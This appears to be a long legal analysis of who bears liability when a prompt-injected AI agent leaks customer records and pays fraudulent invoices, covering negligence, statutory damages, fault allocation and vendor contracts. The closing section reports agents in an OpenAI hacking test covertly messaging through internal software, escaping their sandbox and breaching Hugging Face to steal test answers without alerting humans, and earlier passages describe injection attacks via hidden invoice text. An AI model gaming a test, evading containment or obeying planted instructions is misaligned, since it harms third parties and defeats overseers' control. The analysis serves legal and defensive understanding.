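The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up that group and to refuse wider class actions, arguing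 that each employer made its own decisions. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Mobley's complaint is about how the product normally works, and he alleges no tampering. His theory also depends on the wording of discrimination statutes. The distributor could use the same reasoning in a claim against its platform provider, but it would have to show that the provider made decisions on the distributor's behalf and didn't just rent it software.

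### California's bar on blaming the AI

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Senate committee knew of no defendant who had won with that argument, so the law mostly rules out a defense that might have succeeded in the future.

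Business groups objected that the bill might exclude any evidence of how an AI system behaved. The final text expressly preserves other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Baker Botts, a law firm, emphasises that the section does not create strict liability and covers the whole supply chain, from the model developer to the business using the agent.

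If its customers sued, the distributor could not defend itself by saying that the model had decided on its own to email their records, but it could say that a criminal had planted the instruction, because it would then be blaming a person. A replay that counted the emails could support this defence. If the investigators found only a model error, as at PocketOS, the distributor would have no attacker to blame and would need to argue that it had taken reasonable care or could not have foreseen the error.

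The platform provider faces the same restriction. It could not tell the distributor's customers that the agent had acted alone, but it could say that the distributor gave the agent too much access.

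## Whether the deployer was negligent, and how fault is shared

The people whose records leaked will probably have to prove that the distributor was negligent, which requires showing a duty of care, a breach, causation and damage. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* cites Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault if the courts see AI as socially useful. A business that merely uses AI to pay its bills seems even less likely to be held liable without fault.

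### Duty of care

US state courts disagree about whether a company owes people a general duty to protect their data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital group owed its employees reasonable care in storing their data on internet-connected computers. Thieves had taken the records of about 62,000 employees and used them to file false tax returns. Georgia's highest court refused to recognise such a duty in 2019, after a state employee accidentally emailed the Social Security numbers of more than 4,000 people to about 1,000 recipients.

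Claimants have an easier case in California. Its general negligence statute makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and another statute requires businesses that hold Social Security numbers to maintain reasonable security. The parties would mostly dispute what counts as reasonable. In England, by contrast, the High Court in 2021 dismissed a negligence claim against the electronics retailer DSG over a hack, partly because data protection law already set out the retailer's duties.

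### Published guidance as evidence of reasonable care

No court has yet decided what precautions a reasonable business takes with an AI agent. The law firm Foley says it is unclear whether negligence, product liability or some future law would govern a failure to test for prompt injection. A claimant in a negligence case would start with published guidance.

The best exhibit is probably the joint guidance that the US National Security Agency and agencies from four other countries released on 30 April 2026. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require human approval before high-impact actions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a scenario in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then approve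 payments without setting off any alert. The distributor's agent had a similar combination of powers.

An industry list of the ten main risks for agentic applications supports the same conclusion. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open-source security community, released it in December 2025. More than 100 people contributed, and the review board included representatives of the European Commission and of NIST, the US standards institute. According to the security company Aikido, its recommended measures against hijacking include filtering for injections, limiting the agent's tools, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. ASD (2026), Australia's signals agency, repeated the advice about permissions and approval in July 2026.

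Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the joint guidance lacks the force of law but may shape industry standards and regulators' expectations. In 2016, California's attorney general similarly relied on a private organisation's list of 20 security controls, declaring that a company lacked reasonable security if it had not adopted every relevant one. NIST may eventually supply a more precise standard for agents. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the agency launched a programme to develop one in February. Ohio already gives companies a defence to some data-breach claims if they follow a recognised framework such as NIST's.

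The distributor could object that advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would rule out almost every agent that pays bills, and that few businesses follow it. A jury might well agree that the advice is more cautious than the law requires. But following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time had none.

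The date of the hijack matters too. If it happened in March 2026, the April guidance could not show what the distributor should have known. The OWASP list and the UK National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 article would still count.

### A known risk without a complete defence

The claimants would say that the distributor had plenty of warning. In OWASP's release, one of the list's leaders said that real incidents were already emerging across industry. By February 2026, Spain's data protection authority had warned of instructions hidden in PDFs, and the Grok theft in May showed that planted text could move real money. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

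The distributor would reply that even careful companies get hijacked, and it has good evidence:

- CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from a centre within NIST, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They succeeded at least once against all 13 models.
- In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that none of the models they tested was fully robust.
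- *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, blocked every fixed attack on one model but let through 28% of attacks that adapted to it.
- OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

A successful hijack does not by itself prove that the deployer was careless. Courts can sometimes infer fault from an accident alone, such as when an autonomous car runs a red light, an example the legal scholar Anat Lior gave Axios. But they can do so only if that kind of accident doesn't ordinarily happen when people take care, and on present evidence, hijacks happen even to careful deployers.

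This defence explains why the distributor could not stop the model from obeying the hidden text, but not why an agent that pays invoices could look up Social Security numbers and email them to any address. The distributor could have prevented that with ordinary access settings, which work whatever the model has read. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends limiting tools and actions in ways that no text can override. *AutoDojo* found that some defences built into the system around the model gave protection even against adaptive attacks. The claimants have the stronger case on access, although they would struggle to show that the distributor should have blocked the injection itself.

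The choice of model could also count against a deployer. CAISI reports that attack success rates differed sharply between models, and that capability alone did not explain the differences. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, likewise found that greater capability alone does not make a model robust. A deployer that chose the newest model has not necessarily chosen a safe one. The distributor rents its agent and may have had no choice of model, in which case this criticism would shift to the platform provider.

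A deployer has less excuse for not using a safeguard it can simply switch on. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time without extra safeguards. With two added layers that scanned incoming text and blocked dangerous actions, they never succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result is still consistent with a true success rate of about 2%, and browser tests may not carry over to invoice processing. Even so, a company that had such protection and turned it off would need to explain why.

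Human approval can also fail. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who face too many confirmation requests may click through them, which creates only an illusion of oversight. A clerk who approves 80 payments a day might have approved the attacker's wires without checking them, but would have more reason to look if asked to review only payments to new accounts.

### Weighing the cost of approval against the loss

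Some US judges describe negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the loss the precaution could be expected to prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size.

Suppose the distributor had required an employee to approve every payment to a new or changed account. The following assumptions are invented for the example:

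- It makes 400 such payments a year.
- Each check takes 15 minutes, including a call to a known phone number, and staff time costs $50 an hour. The checks therefore cost $5,000 a year.
- Software changes and late payments cost another $3,000 a year, for a total of $8,000.
- The check stops 90% of fraudulent payments.
- A hijack without the check loses $198,000, as this one did after the bank's recall.

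The check would then save an average of 0.9 × $198,000 = $178,200 per hijack. It pays for itself if the chance of a hijack is above $8,000 ÷ $178,200, or about 4.5% a year, which is roughly one hijack every 22 years.

| Chance of a hijack in a year | Expected yearly saving | Compared with the $8,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,782 | Much less |
| 5% | $8,910 | Slightly more |
| 10% | $17,820 | More than double |

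Nobody knows the true probability for a company like this. If each malicious invoice had a 2% chance of success and three arrived each year, the yearly risk would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, which is enough to justify the check. This calculation probably understates the benefit, because the check would also catch ordinary invoice fraud and the attacker could have ordered more than six wires.

However, the stolen money was the distributor's own. Its failure to check payments would matter mainly if it sued the vendor, which could argue that the distributor had contributed to its own loss. The people in the database would argue instead that the distributor should have removed the agent's access to Social Security numbers and let it email only known addresses. If those precautions cost $3,000 a year and would have prevented the leak, the $340,000 in response costs would justify them at a yearly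 risk of 0.9%, before counting any harm to the people themselves. The distributor would find it much harder to defend omitting these precautions than failing to check payments.

Courts rarely do this calculation openly. Judges normally tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful business would have done, and jurors who already know about the theft may overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Monroy recommends that companies document their risk controls. A dated memo could help the distributor's case if it weighs the options honestly, but could badly hurt that case if it rejects an $8,000 control as a nuisance.

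### Causation and the attacker's crime

A claimant must connect the loss to the particular precaution that the distributor omitted. Unrestricted email caused the leak of customer records, and requiring approval for new payment accounts would not have prevented it. The investigator could test this by replaying the incident with outgoing email limited to known addresses. Someone who later suffers identity theft must also link it to this leak, which is difficult if their Social Security number had already leaked from another company.

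The distributor would next argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. Courts once treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation in many cases. Under the modern US rule, set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, the careless party remains liable if the crime was one of the risks that made its conduct careless.

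California's cases on stolen vehicles illustrate the difference. In 1954, its Supreme Court held that a car owner who had left the keys in the ignition was not liable when a thief ran into someone. In 1964, the same court upheld liability against defendants who had left a two-ton truck unlocked overnight, with the keys inside, in a high-crime area. The truck was more dangerous than a car, and theft was more likely there.

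An agent that reads documents from strangers and holds payment credentials looks more like the truck. The main reason to restrict such an agent is that someone might hijack it, so a hijacking can hardly excuse a deployer who failed to restrict it.

A crime of an unexpected kind might still be a superseding cause. The distributor could reasonably argue this if the attacker used a stolen address to find and assault one of the sole traders, or if a platform engineer secretly disabled safeguards that the distributor had sensibly relied on. Section 1714.46, California's bar on blaming the AI, would not rule out that argument.

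### Proving damage

A claimant in a US federal court must have suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages claims only from the 1,853 whose reports the company had sent to other businesses. Nobody outside the company had seen the misleading files on the other 6,332, and the Court held that a risk of future harm alone was not enough for damages.

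The distributor's customers have a stronger claim than those 6,332 people, because a thief has their records. In 2023, the federal appeals court in New York held that exposing a former employee's name and Social Security number to a hacker was a concrete injury in itself. Some other courts look for signs of misuse, such as stolen data for sale online. If the agent had collected the records but a filter had blocked the email, a damages claim in federal court would probably fail. State courts do not have to follow *TransUnion*, although some apply similar rules.

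The economic loss rule can also be an obstacle, because it generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, without injury or property damage, unless the parties have a special relationship. In 2019, the California Supreme Court used it to reject claims by businesses near Los Angeles that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents from their homes. A sole trader who spent $300 on credit monitoring could face the same objection.

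Courts disagree on how the rule applies to data breaches. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed the hospital employees' claims in *Dittman* because the hospital's duty existed independently of any contract. Some courts have also treated time spent dealing with identity theft as more than a financial loss. Claimants who fear either obstacle will look for a statute that gives them damages directly.

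### Statutory damages in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents sue a business if someone steals certain unencrypted data, including a name with a Social Security number, because the business failed to maintain reasonable security. Each claimant can recover $107 to $799 per incident without proving a financial loss, or their actual losses if those are larger. The range was $100 to $750 until January 2025, and the next adjustment for inflation is due in January 2027.

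The Act covers the distributor because its $60 million revenue exceeds the current threshold of $26.625 million. The 3,900 Californians could therefore claim:

- Minimum: 3,900 × $107 = $417,300
- Maximum: 3,900 × $799 = $3,116,100

The maximum is more than 5% of the distributor's annual revenue and almost six times its direct loss of $538,000. When setting the amount, a court considers factors such as how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful, and how wealthy the defendant is. Most such cases settle for far less than the maximum per person.

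The parties can still dispute reasonable care under the Act, because the claimants must show that poor security led to the theft. The claimants must also give the business 30 days' written notice before suing for the fixed amounts. The business avoids those damages if it cures the violation in that time, but improving security after a leak does not count as a cure. In federal court, the claimants would also need to show a concrete injury under *TransUnion*.

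The 6,400 US customers outside California have no claim under this Act. They would rely on negligence or on their own states' laws.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for financial or other harm caused by a violation. An Article 82 claim suits the distributor's 2,100 EU customers better than a negligence claim, mainly because the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate.

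In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed the data of more than six million people. It held that a successful attack does not in itself prove that security was inadequate, which is also the distributor's main argument. But the agency had to prove that its security was adequate, and a controller is not excused from liability merely because an outsider stole the data. The court also said that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

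The amounts per person tend to be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for simply losing control of data that outsiders had collected from Facebook. At that rate, the 2,100 EU customers would receive €210,000 in total. Courts in other EU countries may award more or less, and a claimant who suffers fraud can ask for the full loss.

### Dividing responsibility

When several parties are at fault, a US jury usually assigns each a percentage, a system called comparative fault. A claimant's own carelessness also reduces the award, but the people in the database did nothing careless. If the distributor sued the vendor, California would reduce the distributor's award in proportion to its own fault, whereas many states give nothing to a claimant who was more at fault than the defendants.

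The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a shared responsibility and sets out which safeguards each party controls. A jury could use a similar list:

| Party | What it controls | Possible fault in the distributor's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How well training prepares the model to resist injections | Releasing a model much easier to hijack than its competitors |
| Platform provider | The harness, filters and default settings | Passing hidden text to the model without a warning or filter |
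| Deployer | Access rights, approval rules and monitoring | Letting an invoice agent read Social Security numbers and email anyone |
| User | The task, and sometimes the permissions | Probably none, because the clerk made an ordinary request |

The attacker normally deserves the largest share of the fault. In a 1991 California case, an assailant attacked a customer in the car park of a bar with poor security. The jury put 75% of the fault on the assailant, 20% on the bar and 5% on the customer. Some states do not let a careless defendant reduce its share by pointing to a deliberate wrongdoer, because carelessness and deliberate wrongdoing are hard to compare.

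### Who pays the attacker's share

If the attacker has disappeared, how much the victims recover depends on the liability rule as well as each party's percentage of fault. Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share, so the victims lose whatever they cannot collect from the attacker. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the full damages from any one defendant. That defendant can then seek *contribution*, or reimbursement from the others for what it paid above its share.

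Under Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), a party that is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own. Without this rule, a security guard who slept through a robbery could owe only a small part of the damages, because most of the fault could be assigned to the robber the guard was supposed to stop. The rule is persuasive rather than binding, and not all states with several liability accept it.

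Suppose the leak causes $600,000 of recoverable financial losses, a jury puts 60% of the fault on the attacker, 30% on the distributor and 10% on the platform provider, and the attacker never pays.

| Rule | Distributor pays | Platform provider pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $180,000 | $60,000 | $360,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with the attacker's share divided 3 to 1 | $450,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
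| Section 14, applied only to the distributor | $540,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

In the second row, the two solvent defendants split the attacker's $360,000 share in proportion to their fault, so the distributor pays another $270,000 and the provider another $90,000. The third row assumes that only the distributor had a duty to guard against the theft. The distributor would dispute that, because resisting hidden instructions is also part of a platform provider's job. If section 14 applied to both, the victims could collect the attacker's share from either.

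California applies the rule in the second row to financial losses. If the victims collected the whole $600,000 from the distributor, the distributor could seek $150,000 from the platform provider, which would probably answer that the contract between the two companies caps its liability at $120,000.

For distress and other non-financial harm, California has applied several liability since voters approved Proposition 51 in 1986. If the same victims also proved $100,000 of distress, the distributor would pay $30,000 and the provider $10,000, and the other $60,000 would go unpaid. Under this rule, the bar in the car park case owed only its 20% share of the customer's non-financial damages.

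The EU customers do not face this gap. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller or processor that bears any responsibility for the damage owes the victim the full amount. It can then recover from the others their shares, based on their responsibility. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. The distributor would need evidence of either to recover part of the compensation from the platform provider.

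## Claims against the vendor

The distributor pays its platform provider $120,000 a year, and their contract limits any claim to the same amount. The 12,400 people in the database never agreed to that limit, so they may be able to recover more from the provider than the distributor can. The model developer has no contract with the distributor or with those people.

### Four possible claims

| Claimant | Against the platform provider | Against the model developer |
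|---|---|---|
| The distributor | Breach of contract, up to the cap | Negligence or product liability, which rarely cover purely financial loss |
| People whose records leaked | Negligence, product liability or a privacy statute, with no cap | The same claims, but the developer's conduct is further from the leak |

In the earlier example of joint and several liability, the leak caused $600,000 of recoverable financial losses, and the jury put 10% of the fault on the provider. The victims could collect the whole sum from the provider, which would then ask the distributor for $450,000. Many liability caps protect both parties to a contract. If this one does, the distributor might owe the provider only $120,000, and the provider would bear the other $480,000.

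Standard terms often require the customer to indemnify the vendor (cover what the vendor owes to others) for claims arising from the customer's use of the product, and they often exempt this obligation from the liability cap. The distributor could then have to repay the vendor in full. However, courts usually want clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

### What the contract promises

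To claim more than a refund, the distributor has to find a promise the provider broke. A *warranty* is a promise about the product, such as that the agent will work substantially as its documentation describes. If the documentation says the agent ignores instructions inside invoices, the hijack is good evidence of a breach. Most vendors promise much less and disclaim every other warranty. A sales page that calls the agent "secure" may not help, because business contracts usually state that they contain the whole agreement.

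The contract may also include a promise to protect customer data with appropriate security measures. The provider would argue that it kept this promise, because nobody broke into its servers and the agent used the credentials that the distributor gave it. The distributor would argue that the provider promised to prevent unauthorised disclosure, and that 12,400 records went to a thief. The contract's definition of a security incident could decide the dispute. The distributor has the stronger argument if the definition covers unauthorised disclosure of customer data, and the provider does if it covers only intrusion into the provider's systems.

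AI vendors offer indemnities, but mostly against claims that their products infringe copyright or other intellectual property. Such an indemnity would not cover a lawsuit over leaked Social Security numbers.

Even if the distributor proves a breach, the provider may argue that some of the losses, such as the stolen wires, are indirect. Direct loss follows naturally from a breach, while indirect or consequential loss depends on the customer's particular circumstances, and most vendors exclude liability for it. In 2016, a federal appeals court applied such an exclusion against a company whose email list had leaked from its marketing provider, Silverpop. The court held that the list's lost value was consequential, so the company recovered nothing for it. To prevent this argument, a customer can have the contract list stolen payments, notification letters and investigation costs as direct losses.

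### Standard terms of four vendors

The table summarises business terms that four large vendors published between 2023 and 2025. Vendors often revise these terms and negotiate different ones with large customers, so a deployer has to check the version it accepted.

| Vendor | What the customer is responsible for | Usual cap | Notable exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Judging whether output suits the task and needs human review | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Indemnity for intellectual property claims |
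| OpenAI | All activity under its account | Amount paid in the previous 12 months | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities |
| Microsoft | Controlling who uses the product, and any use that breaks the agreement | For subscriptions, the amount paid in the previous 12 months | Breach of confidentiality, but claims about customer data stay under the cap |
| Google Cloud | Complying with the terms and making reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised use | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fraud, infringement of intellectual property and indemnities |

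None of these terms makes the vendor liable for everything an agent does. OpenAI's wording is the broadest, because it covers activity under the customer's account, which includes a hijacked agent's tool calls. Its terms also excluded indirect loss unless OpenAI breached its security duties, but the liability cap applied even then. After such a breach, a customer could claim more kinds of loss but could not recover more than the cap.

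Consumers have even less protection. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reads Anthropic's spring 2026 consumer terms as making users fully responsible for the consequences of Claude's actions on their behalf. It adds that the law in this area is still emerging. Consumer protection law may prevent a company from enforcing such a term against an individual.

### When a cap fails

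Under the contract, the distributor can recover at most $120,000 of its $538,000 direct loss, or about 22%. If it had also paid the leak victims and wanted the provider's $150,000 share back, its claims would total $688,000. A cap on all liability "arising out of or related to" the contract would probably cover both claims, leaving the distributor $568,000 short.

Section 1668 of the California Civil Code prevents a party from contracting out of responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also bars clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. But the court allowed businesses to limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract, even a deliberate one, if the breach violates no separate legal duty.

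A vendor rarely causes a hijack wilfully, so the distributor would more likely allege gross negligence. In California, this means a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a careful party would do. Courts there have refused to enforce some agreements that release a party from liability for gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire alarm company's dispatcher had ignored a signal from a skyscraper. New York's highest court held that the company could not rely on its contract's limits on liability if its conduct amounted to reckless indifference.

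A provider would probably not be grossly negligent if it tested its filters and missed a new form of hidden text. It would be at serious risk of that finding if it switched off a working filter to save money after reports of attacks. Bankr, which lost an earlier block when it rewrote its agent, falls somewhere between these examples. A court would want to know whether anyone there noticed that the block was missing.

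The distributor could also argue that section 1668 applies even without gross negligence because the provider violated California's data security statute. But the distributor would have to show that the statute covered the provider and that the provider's security was unreasonable.

Negotiating a better cap beforehand is more reliable. Many business contracts set a higher limit for data breaches, such as five times the annual fees, which would be $600,000 for the distributor. If that limit covered the $340,000 in response costs, and the stolen payments fell under the ordinary cap, the distributor could recover $460,000, leaving a loss of $78,000. The provider might still dispute whether a hijack counts as a "data breach" under the contract.

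### Clorox v. Cognizant and Delta v. CrowdStrike

A lawsuit over conventional technology shows how customers try to get past contractual limits on liability. In August 2023, hackers phoned a help desk that the IT company Cognizant ran for Clorox, the maker of cleaning products. Clorox sued in California in July 2025, alleging that Cognizant's staff gave out new passwords without checking who was calling. It is seeking $380 million and accuses Cognizant of gross negligence as well as breach of contract. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow help desk service, not to manage cybersecurity.

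In Clorox's account, the help desk employee acted much like a hijacked agent, using real authority to carry out a stranger's request. Clorox says it had given Cognizant a written procedure for verifying callers, so it can cite a specific rule that Cognizant allegedly broke. The distributor can cite no such rule unless its contract included one, such as a requirement that the provider remove invisible text from documents.

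Delta Air Lines sued the security company CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. That July, a faulty CrowdStrike update had crashed millions of Windows computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers had said that the contract limited the company's liability to single-digit millions.

In May 2025, a judge let Delta continue with claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so her ruling did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or whether the liability cap applied.

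The distributor would find it harder to make a similar allegation. A single test could have revealed CrowdStrike's error, whereas a provider can test an agent against thousands of injections and still miss one that works. If the provider had never tested the agent, the distributor's claim would be much closer to Delta's.

### Product liability in the United States

Product liability does not depend on a contract, so a liability cap agreed between two companies does not bind an injured outsider. It traditionally covered physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is an exception. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot service, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her claims continue and treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged harm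 came from its design rather than from the ideas in its conversations. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, because she had alleged that Google helped integrate its language model into the app. By the same reasoning, a model developer could share liability for an agent that another company built, though selling access to a general model would probably not be enough.

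*Design defect.* In California, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury. If the claimant relies on causation, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design. In a claim against a platform provider, this could be an agent that needs a person's approval before emailing customer records to a new address. An alternative design for the model itself is harder to describe, because no developer has a model that resists every injection.

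*Failure to warn.* A maker must warn of risks that users would not otherwise recognise. Vendors have warned publicly about prompt injection for years, which weakens a business customer's claim. A vendor is more exposed if it mentioned the risk only in technical documents while recommending that customers give the agent full access to their email. A warning may not excuse a dangerous default setting that the vendor could easily have changed.

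Neither theory helps the distributor much. The economic loss rule also limits product liability claims, so a business that loses only money normally has to rely on its contract. The people in the database face the same obstacle unless they can show another kind of injury, as Garcia could because her son had died.

Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and restrict developers' use of contracts to limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools if the developers published technical information about them. A 2025 Rhode Island bill proposed strict liability for some injuries that AI systems cause to people who were not using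 them. According to Zweifel-Keegan, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks new legislation should be considered only if product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient.

### The EU's new product liability directive

Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that a company places on the EU market after 9 December 2026. The distributor was already using its agent, so the 1985 directive would normally apply to the agent. But a substantial update after that date could bring an existing product under the new rules.

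The new directive settles several questions that US courts still dispute:

- Software is a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.
- Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety when they decide whether a product was defective.
- A manufacturer stays liable for a defect that comes from failing to supply a necessary security update within its control.
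- The manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. A court can still reduce it if the victim was careless.
- A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

The rule on third parties matters most after a hijack. A US vendor might try to assign, say, 60% of the fault to the attacker, but an EU manufacturer of a defective agent would owe the victim the full amount and would itself have to pursue the attacker.

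Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A victim who cannot replay the incident because the developer has withdrawn the model would have good reason to invoke these rules.

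A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. Prompt injection is well known in the industry, so a manufacturer could not use this defence merely because no complete cure exists. It would do better to argue that the agent was not defective, since the public is not entitled to expect an agent that nobody can hijack.

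The directive's limits are strict, however. Only natural persons can claim, so the distributor cannot. The claim must be for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property and data that people use only for professional purposes do not count. A leak does not count as destruction or corruption because it only copies data, and neither a privacy violation nor purely financial loss is enough by itself.

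Most of the distributor's 2,100 EU customers would therefore get nothing under the directive and would have to claim under Article 82 of the GDPR instead. A family whose hijacked household agent deleted its photographs would have a better claim under the directive.

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a draft law in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges in that country must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so negligence claims still depend mainly on each country's law.

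### How much vendors should pay

The best argument for making vendors pay is that they control the parts of the agent that their customers cannot change. The model developer trains the model, and the platform provider decides whether hidden text reaches it. Both can see attacks across many customers and can protect all those customers with one repair. The distributor sees only its own invoices and may not know which attacks the provider has stopped elsewhere.

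A vendor can also spread the cost across its customers. Suppose a platform provider has 2,000 customers, hijackers succeed against 1% of them each year, and each of those customers loses $538,000. The losses would total $10.76 million a year, or $5,380 per customer, which the provider could recover by raising its $120,000 fee by about 4.5%. Without this arrangement, an uninsured customer would face a 1% chance each year of losing the full $538,000.

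This calculation assumes the hijacks are independent. If one new injection worked against 200 customers in the same week, the provider would owe $107.6 million, almost half its $240 million annual revenue. It might go bankrupt and leave its customers with nothing, which is one reason vendors insist on liability caps.

Vendors can also argue strongly that customers are responsible for what their agents can access. The customer gave an agent for paying invoices access to Social Security numbers, and the vendor may have had no way of knowing that they were in the database. If vendors had to pay for every hijack, customers would have less reason to restrict their agents. And because no defence stops every injection, liability without fault would make even the most careful vendor pay, although probably less often than others.

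These arguments suggest dividing liability according to control. A provider should pay when it passed invisible text to the model without filtering it, chose unsafe default settings or ignored known attacks. The deployer should pay for losses that result from giving the agent access the task did not require. Where both failed, as in the distributor's case, a cap of one year's fees makes the provider's share of the loss too small for what it controlled. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) favours combining several approaches to protect the public while still allowing agents to be developed.

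### The Hugging Face intrusion

The largest legal dispute over an agent so far arose from a test OpenAI ran in the spring and summer of 2026 to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* explains that the test, ExploitGym, gave an agent hundreds of real vulnerabilities to exploit. The model inferred that the answers were probably stored on Hugging Face and that stealing them was the most efficient way to score well.

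The fullest public chronology comes from a later complaint that draws on technical reports by OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises it. OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking. It cut the agents off from the internet but gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. The agents secretly used Artifactory to exchange messages, then exploited a flaw to make it send internet requests for them.

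| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | By this date, agents have reached the internet |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of Artifactory |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised copy offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents soon build a new message board |
| 10–11 July | Agents use leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
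| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 29 September | A nonprofit sues OpenAI |
| 30 September | The FTC confirms an investigation |
| 14 October | The FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The malicious dataset caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential information, including credentials for its live systems. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of the network to having administrator access across several groups of servers. According to the complaint, METR found that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning but did not try to notify a human.

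Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew whose agents were responsible, as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports. Its logs record about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

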